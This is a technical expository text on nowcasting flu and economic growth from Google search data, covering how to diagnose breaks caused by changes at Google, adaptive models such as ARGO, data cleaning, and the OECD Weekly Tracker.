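Worried but healthy people use every search engine, so checking a second engine can't show whether alarm or illness is behind the searches. Data on emergency department visits can help where the health department collects it quickly, as in New York City. A count of news stories also helps, by showing a possible source of alarm. In Cai and Sousa-Pinto's study, the share of US news stories about flu was outside its forecast range in 14 weeks, mostly in early 2020. A forecaster could have seen this at the time without waiting for CDC data, although heavy coverage doesn't prove that people aren't ill.

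### Saved copies and a record of changes

The number of searches people made last winter is fixed, so if a forecaster downloads the figures again and they differ from a saved copy, the cause must be sampling, added noise, rescaling or a new method at Google. Saving several copies on different days shows how much downloads normally vary. If later copies fall well outside that range and no new peak has changed the scale, Google has probably changed its method.

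The new request must match the old one exactly. Hölzl and colleagues sent the same request about "Barack Obama" from internet addresses in the United States, Germany and Austria and got different values, especially for recent searches and small markets. They also advise against using Google's ready-made topics, because Google doesn't disclose which searches a topic includes. In one of their tests, a topic sometimes had lower values than a single term that should have been part of it. Cai and Sousa-Pinto used the flu topic, so a change in its contents could in principle have contributed to their results, though it is unlikely to explain a peak in the same week as the emergency declaration.

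If the figures for the old period haven't changed, the forecaster can rule out that Google recalculated them. Google may still have started using a new method for new searches only.

A log of announced changes can suggest a cause, but Google changes its search engine so often that some entry will nearly always fit the date of the break. The log is more useful if the forecaster writes down in advance which search terms each change should affect, and in which direction. The log will also have gaps because, according to *The Rise of AI Search*, companies rarely announce which subjects get AI answers.

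### Sending the same queries again

An audit can find changes that Google doesn't announce. Researchers send a fixed list of queries, save the results and send the same list again later. A difference in the results can't come from people typing different things, because the queries are identical.

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo sent 11,372 real queries through a service that collects Google's results automatically. They covered seven countries in October and November 2024 and again in August and September 2025, then added 236 countries that autumn. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%.

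The team says the rise in overviews on COVID-19 queries, from 1% to 66%, came "almost overnight" after an executive order that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term. But they took no measurements between November 2024 and late August 2025, so their data can't show how quickly the rise happened or whether it followed the order. The figures are based on only 74 queries, though the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

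Grossman and colleagues provide a public set of 11,500 queries that others can use for repeated audits. It includes 5,000 representative searches by real people, along with questions, shopping searches and "near me" searches. They collected the results on December 7 and 8, 2025, imitating a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the representative searches. A single collection can't show change, but researchers can compare later results with this one.

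They also measured how much results vary when nothing has changed by sending 100 queries twice at the same time. The table gives the average rank-biased overlap between two sets of results.

| What differs between the two requests | Ordinary results | Sources in AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Location | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Device | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 0.69 between the sources of this month's and last month's overviews is therefore not evidence of a change. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer between audits would look like a change at Google. Automated collection itself seems to have little effect on the results, since they matched those in a signed-in browser (0.79) almost as well as they matched a second automated run (0.81).

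Even with a fixed list of searches, users' behaviour can affect the results. Overviews appeared for 4.8% of searches that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer. If Google holds back overviews while a subject is new, a sudden flu outbreak could change the page for "flu" because of what other people are searching for. Both real behaviour and the interface would then have caused the break in the data.

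Both teams analysed overviews and links, but a flu model may be more sensitive to changes in autocomplete and related searches. A forecaster would need to record those features too, and more often than once a year. An audit can show when the results page changed, but the forecaster still needs search counts to judge whether people responded.

### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a forecaster's model uses only the term "flu symptoms". The search index for that term rises by 12% in a week, which raises the model's estimate from 2.0% to 2.2% of doctor visits. The forecaster averages several downloads of the index, which normally differ by 2% or 3%, and makes four comparisons.

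| Series | Earlier value | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flu symptoms", last week and this week | 50 | 56 | +12% |
| "Signs of flu", last week and this week | 40 | 34 | −15% |
| "Toothache", last week and this week | 71 | 72 | +1% |
| "Flu symptoms" last November, saved copy and new download | 44 | 44 | 0% |

If 12% more people were ill, "signs of flu" should have risen to about 45, but it fell to 34. If the total number of searches had shrunk enough to raise every share by 12%, "toothache" should be near 80. If Google had recompiled its history and raised the figures by 12%, last November's value should be about 49. The forecaster can add the two flu terms because they came from the same request, and their total is 90 in both weeks.

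The most likely explanation is that some people switched from one wording to the other. The user base rarely changes that much in a week, so a new autocomplete suggestion probably caused the switch. The forecaster can check by typing the same first few letters as in last week's audit. If "flu symptoms" has moved to the top of the list, that is strong evidence that autocomplete was the cause. If the suggestions haven't changed, a news report or health campaign that used the phrase may be responsible.

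Using the sum of both terms brings the estimate back to 2.0%. This correction is reasonable but uncertain, because a small fall in illness could have cancelled out extra searches that the suggestion prompted.

The diagnosis worked because searches for the synonym fell. If both flu terms had risen by 12%, the same four series would have been consistent with more illness, a news scare or a search suggestion that promoted flu searches in general. The forecaster would then have needed an audit or data from outside search engines to tell these apart. The next table gives the pattern to expect from each cause.

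| Cause | Flu synonyms | Control queries | Old period, downloaded again | Bing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More illness | Rise together | Steady | Same | Rises too | Over weeks, often at different times in different regions |
| News alarm | Rise together, worried wordings most | Usually steady | Same | Rises too | Within days, everywhere |
| Interface effect | Often change relative to each other | Steady unless the feature covers them | Same | Steady unless Bing makes a similar change | When the feature launches |
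| Composition effect | Change if groups differ in wording or interest | Change by different amounts | Same | May gain the users Google loses | Usually over months or years |
| Collection effect | Often change together, rare terms most | Change too | Differs if Google recompiles it | Steady | On one date |

"Same" here means within the usual difference between downloads. If two causes act at once, the data may match no row.

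### How often researchers check

Few researchers make even the simpler checks. Hölzl and colleagues at the University of Mannheim reviewed 360 social science studies published up to December 2021, and the table gives their counts.

| What the studies did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason for their choice of search terms | 208 | 58% |
| Checked in any way that the terms measured what they were meant to | 125 | 35% |
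| Compared the search data with another measure of the same thing | 77 | 21% |
| Checked that the terms did not merely match by chance, for example against random terms | 8 | 2% |
| Downloaded more than one sample | 26 | 7% |
| Acknowledged that Google's users may not represent the population | 55 | 15% |

Only four studies justified and checked their search terms, took several samples and acknowledged the limits of Google's user base. Peer-reviewed studies did no better than the rest. In 24% of the studies, the reviewers couldn't find all the basic details of the download, such as the region or time unit, so nobody could repeat the download exactly.

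The review left out studies of the spread of disease, so flu researchers may be more careful. Most of the studies also used searches to measure public interest, which often has no official figure to compare with. About half of the studies of attitudes or behaviour made some check.

Hölzl and colleagues recommend such checks but add that a researcher who has validated a term can keep using it for smaller areas and shorter periods than the original comparison covered. This seems too permissive, because data for small places are much noisier and a term that tracked a survey in 2015 may not do so after Google has changed its pages.

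Google keeps its list of surging searches, called Trending Now, for only seven days, so researchers can't go back to Google later for copies they didn't save. Urman and colleagues saved the list daily. Their archive has 7.6 million episodes from 125 countries between November 28, 2024, and January 3, 2026, with about 14 days missing. Each record gives the start time, the place, a rough search volume and the search wordings that Google grouped together. A flu researcher could use the archive to check whether a jump in flu searches coincided with a news event, or whether a control query was surging that week.

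The archive doesn't contain old versions of the search index. It also misses slow changes, because Google lists a search only when it rises quickly above the level Google predicted. It reports volumes in broad bands, so a rise from 110,000 searches to 180,000 can stay within "100K+". Google could also change how it detects or groups surges, which would create a break in the archive.

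## Models that adapt to breaks

Finding the cause of a break takes time, and sometimes the data aren't enough to identify it. Many forecasters therefore use models that recalibrate, re-estimating their coefficients as new official figures arrive. This works whatever caused the break, but the errors continue while the model adjusts, and the correction ends if the official figures stop.

### Forgetting old data

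The simplest method is a rolling window. Each week the forecaster fits the model to the latest m weeks and ignores everything earlier, choosing the coefficients β that minimise

Σ over the last m weeks of (yₛ − xₛ′β)²

where yₛ is the official figure for week s and xₛ holds a constant and that week's search data. Down-weighting keeps the older weeks but counts them less as they age:

Σ over all past weeks of λᵗ⁻ˢ × (yₛ − xₛ′β)²

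Here t is the current week and λ is a number slightly below 1. If λ is 0.981, the week one year ago counts 37% as much as the latest week.

Suppose Google adds a search suggestion that permanently raises flu searches by a fifth, so that a model estimates flu at 2.4% of doctor visits instead of 2.0%. The table shows how far each method has corrected the estimate 26 weeks later, if only the intercept needs to change. The last column assumes that weekly errors are independent.

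| Method | Weight on weeks since the change | Estimate (true level 2.0%) | Chance error in the intercept, against a 104-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104-week window | 25% | 2.3% | Same |
| 52-week window | 50% | 2.2% | 1.4 times |
| 26-week window | 100% | 2.0% | Twice |
| Down-weighting, λ = 0.981 | 39% | 2.2% | Same |

Half a year after the change, only a quarter of the data in the 104-week window comes from after it, so most of the error remains. Down-weighting older weeks adapts faster at first for the same amount of chance error, but it never removes the old data's influence completely. After two years, the 104-week window contains no data from before the change, while down-weighting still gives those weeks 14% of the weight.

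A short window adds more estimation error when the model has many coefficients. Estimating k coefficients from m weeks of data raises the expected squared error of a forecast by a fraction of roughly k/m. With two coefficients, cutting the window from 104 weeks to 26 raises that addition from 2% to 8%. With 20 coefficients, it rises from 19% to 77%, and the formula gives too low a figure when k is close to m. A 26-week window from April to September also contains hardly any flu, so it gives little information about how searches respond to an epidemic. Even a two-year window can omit rare events. By January 2013, for example, it would no longer have included the 2009 pandemic.

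Someone without access to a model's inputs can still correct its output. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) compares this with refitting the whole model, which takes more resources, using Google Flu Trends as an example. For 2009, the two options were about equally good across the range of attitudes to uncertainty that the paper considers. Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014, which the paper overlooks when it states that Google never refitted it after 2009.

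### Adding past official figures

The best-known adaptive flu model is ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), which Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built from public data. It combines the official figures for the past 52 weeks with 100 search terms:

yₜ = μ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂ + β₁X₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀,ₜ + ε

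yₜ is the logit of the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Xᵢ,ₜ is the log of the search index for term i, after adding 0.5 so that zeros have a log. The team re-estimates the coefficients every week from the latest 104 weeks.

That leaves 153 coefficients and only 104 weeks of data, so countless sets of coefficients would fit the past perfectly. ARGO chooses among them with the LASSO, which minimises

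sum of squared errors + c × (|α₁| + … + |α₅₂| + |β₁| + … + |β₁₀₀|)

The larger c is, the more a coefficient has to improve the fit to be included. When the inputs are unrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.05 becomes zero.

ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week, compared with 38 in Santillana and colleagues' earlier model, because many terms added nothing once ARGO included past official figures. It often gave a weight of zero to accidental matches such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings".

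The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of four methods, divided by the error from repeating the previous week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than repeating that figure. The last column shows the results for a regression on the past three weeks' figures.

| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Santillana and colleagues' model | Past official figures only |
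|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009–July 2015 | 0.61 | 2.22 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2010–11 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 2011–12 | 0.81 | 3.02 | 2.03 | 1.05 |
| 2012–13 | 0.69 | 4.45 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 2013–14 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 2014–15 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's typical error was about 0.21 percentage points and Google's was 0.77. The team ran the test after the fact, but they gave ARGO official figures only up to the previous week. Using CDC's first releases instead of its revised figures hardly changed the results.

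Two episodes show how ARGO adapts. In the week ending May 2, 2009, as swine flu began to spread, its estimate was too low because past figures pointed to a quiet spring. The next week's fit gave more weight to searches and less to past figures. In the 2012–13 season, when searches surged, ARGO missed the peak by one week, compared with two for Santillana and colleagues' model and about four for Google. One new week out of 104 can change the fit this much because squaring the errors gives an extreme week a lot of influence. Last week's official figure also enters the estimate directly, so the estimate starts to follow it even before the coefficients change.

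Yang and colleagues concede that a sudden change to the search engine would make ARGO less accurate, though they expect it to recover quickly. Their results don't isolate the effect of such a change. Compared with repeating last week's figure, ARGO did worst in 2011–12, the first winter after Google added suggested searches. But flu was so mild that winter that repeating last week's figure was already accurate to within 0.16 points, which left little room for improvement.

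Later versions extend the method to smaller areas, where search data are noisier. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports errors 30% lower than the best alternative tested for US regions. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) reports an average reduction of 28% for states. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* combines a state version of ARGO, which also uses electronic health records, with flu activity in other states. The combination beat ARGO alone in more than three-quarters of the states studied.

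### Coefficients that drift

A rolling window treats the coefficients as constant within the window. A model with time-varying coefficients lets them change a little every week:

yₜ = xₜ′βₜ + εₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

where ηₜ is a small random change. The forecaster decides how large these changes tend to be, or estimates it from the data. If the model has only an intercept, the weekly update is

new intercept = old intercept + K × latest forecast error

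K settles at a value that depends on the size of the drift compared with the noise in the official figures. If the standard deviation of the weekly drift is 10% of the noise's standard deviation, K settles at about 0.095. After a lasting shift, the model then removes 9.5% of the remaining error each week, and 93% of the initial error within 26 weeks. If the ratio is 1.9%, K is about 0.019, and the model gives the same estimates in the long run as down-weighting with λ at 0.981.

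A model with many search terms has to divide each forecast error among their coefficients. It changes a coefficient most when that coefficient is uncertain and its search term was unusually active that week. The division can easily be wrong, because one official figure a week isn't enough to identify which of 100 terms has changed its meaning.

Bayesian structural time series models also have parts that change over time, so it is easy to assume that their search coefficients change too. In the standard version, they don't:

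yₜ = levelₜ + seasonₜ + xₜ′β + εₜ

The level and the seasonal pattern drift, while β stays fixed. Woloszko cites Scott and Varian, who used this type of model with Google data. Their version starts by assuming that each search term has some chance of a coefficient of exactly zero, which keeps most of a long list of terms out of the model.

A drifting level can correct for a search suggestion that raises flu searches by the same percentage all year, but it can't properly correct for a change in how strongly searches respond to illness. Suppose the odds that a doctor visit is for flu-like illness double, raising the true share of such visits from 2.0% to 3.9%. Flu searches used to double as well, but now rise by only 41% because answer pages save people a second search. A model with the old slope estimates 2.8%. The level then drifts upward to close the gap and ends up too high when the epidemic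 fades, and the same thing happens the next winter. A drifting slope could adjust to the new response, but mainly in winter, because flu levels vary too little in summer to estimate the slope.

### Cleaning the search data first

Recalibration can't restore information that Google's sampling and masking have removed. Djorno and colleagues therefore process the search data in three steps before any model uses them.

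The first step reduces the number of zeros. From 28,580 series of flu-related searches, the team kept 814 in which at most 30% of the values were zero. They sorted another 8,841 into 341 groups and dropped the rest, including series with more than 99% zeros. They formed the groups by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges series that rise and fall together. The team then requested each group from Google Trends as a single query, joining the terms with a plus sign, so that Google applied its privacy threshold to the combined searches.

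In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus" was 96% zeros, the one for "high fever" 63%, and the one for "symptoms of pneumonia" 86%. Requesting the three terms together gave a series with 40% zeros. Downloading them separately and adding them up gave 60% zeros, because Google had already masked many of the values.

The second step smooths the noisiest series, 622 of the remaining 1,155. The team fits a smooth curve f to a rolling window of past values x by minimising

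Σ (xₜ − fₜ)² + c × ∫ (f″)² dt

The first term keeps the curve close to the data, and the second penalises sharp bends. The method keeps only the curve's last point, then moves the window forward a week and fits again. Fitting one curve to the whole series would be simpler, but it would use later weeks to smooth earlier ones, so a model tested on the smoothed data would benefit from information that no live forecaster could have had.

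The third step removes long-term trends. The team uses a statistical test to check whether each series varies around a stable level, a straight line or a curve. They subtract the line or curve, and replace a series that fits none of these patterns with its week-to-week changes. They estimate the trends only from data before the test period. This handles slow drift better than sudden changes in Google's methods, because subtracting a straight line can't remove a step. It also creates an error if a trend ends and the team keeps subtracting it.

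The team tested the processed data on flu hospital admissions, forecasting one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024 for the country, the 50 states and Washington, DC. Hospitals had to report admissions only from February 2022, so the team extended the record back to 2012 with other CDC flu data. Their forecasting model was

Δyₜ = μ + φΔyₜ₋₁ + θεₜ₋₁ + β₁x₁,ₜ + … + βₖxₖ,ₜ + εₜ

where Δyₜ is the change in admissions from the previous week and the x's are the search series. They refitted it every week on a 104-week window. The table gives its average squared error divided by that of the same model without searches.

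| Search data in the model | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data raised the squared error of the forecasts by 54% nationally and 22% in the states, while fully processed data lowered it by 58% and 24%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error with processed data fell by less, about 35% nationally and 13% in the states. Processed data improved the forecasts in 88% of the states, while raw data improved them in only four locations.

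Grouping accounts for most of the improvement, but the team also selected inputs differently for the two versions. They kept the 2% of raw series that best matched past admissions and the best 25% of processed series, with a maximum of 35 series in each case. Picking the best 2% of a very large pool favours accidental matches, and this model has no penalty to remove them. A penalised method like ARGO's might have avoided some of the damage from the raw data.

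The national figure of 58% is also less certain than it looks. It covers 80 weeks, and a few weeks of heavy flu can dominate an average of squared errors. One significance test found no clear difference between the models with and without searches (p = 0.37), while another found a barely significant one (p = 0.044). The state result has a much smaller p-value, about 3 in a million, but that test treats 4,080 weekly state errors as independent, even though the same epidemic affects many states at once.

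### The OECD Weekly Tracker

The OECD's Weekly Tracker estimates economic growth without using past GDP, because GDP is a quarterly figure and Woloszko wanted an estimate that could change every week. The tracker uses a neural network, so the effect of one kind of search can depend on the others and on the country. A single country had only 61 quarters of data, so Woloszko trained the model on 46 countries together, which gave 2,806 observations. In the journal version, Woloszko (2024) says this wide coverage compensates for the short history of such data.

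Across countries, the tracker's typical error was 17% lower than that of a model using only past GDP growth. It was 8% lower in 2008–10 and 41% lower in 2020. The tracker's error was about half as large as the GDP-only model's in the United States but a third larger in Russia, and it was larger in 11 of the 43 countries with published results. In the second quarter of 2020, the tracker got the direction of growth right everywhere except South Korea, but it captured only about 60% of the fall on average.

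To deal with Google's collection changes of January 2011 and January 2016, Woloszko splices the series. For 2011 the rule is

spliced value = published value − (January 2011 value − January 2010 value)

for every month from January 2011 on. Suppose a series stood at 40 in January 2010 and 52 in January 2011, because Google's new method added 8 and real interest added 4. Woloszko subtracts 12 from every later value, which removes the jump but also the real rise of 4.

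The spliced values are then 4 too low compared with those of 2010, so annual growth is wrong throughout 2011. From January 2012, both months in each annual comparison have the same shift, so the error largely cancels. Woloszko therefore leaves 2011 and 2016 out of the tracker and its accuracy figures, although they make up about 12% of the data. The 17% improvement does not measure accuracy in those two years. For the 33 topics, which the model uses without comparing them to the previous year, the rise would also be missing from all later values.

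The tracker's data appear to end in April 2023. A copy on the data-hosting site Alphacast, titled *Activity*, runs to April 23 of that year and is labelled "discontinued". According to the OECD's *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth*, the organisation is updating the tracker's data, software and methods to keep it relevant and effective after COVID, and will publish no new data during the review.

### What searches add to past figures

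Adaptive models may be unnecessary if recent official figures predict the present nearly as well. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple rule, which forecasts that this week's flu percentage will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's first releases, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

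In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), the team also tried adding part of the latest change:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

The average error was between 0.172 and 0.198 points for every value of a from 0 to 1, so following the trend helped only a little.

The rule does well after a break because it has no coefficients that a break could make inaccurate. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, attributes its success to this adaptability rather than to its simplicity. If the average level of flu shifts permanently from 2% to 3%, a model with a fixed average of 2% is one point too low every week until someone updates it. Because the rule repeats last week's level, it is one point too low in the first week and then correct on average. But it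 also carries last week's random noise into this week's forecast, and it lags behind every change. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true level.

Google Flu Trends was also a weak benchmark. ARGO's average absolute error was 35% lower than that of the same one-week rule, which Yang and colleagues used as their baseline, partly because ARGO drew on a longer history of official figures. A cleaner comparison is between their regression on three past figures and the same regression with Google's estimate added. Both were refitted weekly on a two-year window, and errors are again relative to the one-week rule.

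| Period | Past figures only | With Google's estimate | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.81 | 0.58 | −29% |
| 2010–11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −24% |
| 2011–12 | 1.05 | 1.38 | +31% |
| 2012–13 | 1.19 | 1.28 | +7% |
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.99 | +2% |
| 2014–15 | 0.93 | 0.91 | −2% |

The first row overstates the value of the search data, because Google had fitted its revised model to part of the pandemic. The 2010–11 season doesn't have this problem, since it came afterwards. In the two winters when Google's estimates were too high, adding them made the forecasts worse, even though the model was refitted every week. Lazer and colleagues' combined model, however, was more accurate with Google's estimates over much the same period, perhaps because it also used Google's recent errors.

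Search data is most useful when the present differs sharply from the recent past. The OECD tracker had its largest advantage in 2020, when past growth did not predict the collapse. In the flu data, week-to-week changes in ARGO's estimates correlated at 0.76 with the real changes, compared with 0.39 for the regression on past figures.

Searches also become more useful when official figures are late. Katsikopoulos and colleagues assume that CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday. If a figure is delayed until the following Monday, a forecaster using the rule on Friday has to rely on the previous figure, which is two weeks old.

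### Breaks that adaptation hides

Relying on past official figures makes a model accurate after a break, but it also makes the break harder to see. Suppose a forecaster uses

estimate = 0.8 × last week's official figure + 0.2 × search-based estimate

and flu stays at 2.0% of doctor visits. A new search suggestion then raises the search-based estimate to 2.4%. The combined estimate is 2.08%, an error that few people would notice.

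The cumulative-sum chart from the earlier worked example takes about 10 weeks to detect this break in a search-only model, but would take about 60 weeks on average in the combined model. This assumes that the combined model's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the break shifts them by only 0.4 standard deviations. Recalibration may meanwhile reduce the weight on searches, making the error even smaller. The forecaster can avoid this delay by running a search-only model alongside the main one and charting its errors separately. Recording the weight the main model gives to searches would also help.

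If the official figures stop, the forecaster has to use the model's own previous estimate in place of last week's figure. Each week's error then carries over into the next, and the hidden break reappears:

error after n weeks = 0.4 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Weeks since the last official figure | Combined estimate (true level 2.0%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08% |
| 2 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.24% |
| 10 | 2.36% |
| 20 | 2.40% |

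After ten weeks, the model is almost as wrong as the searches alone. It also can't recalibrate, because it has no official figures to compare its estimates with. If earlier recalibration had already cut the weight on searches to zero, the model would avoid this error but would miss a new outbreak entirely. Such gaps were routine in the data used to build the first Google Flu Trends model, because CDC published no figures outside the flu season.

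A missing GDP release affects the OECD tracker less because the tracker doesn't use past GDP as an input. For the same reason, a break in its search data affects the estimate in full from the first week, and the model can't adjust to the new relationship until quarterly GDP figures are available.
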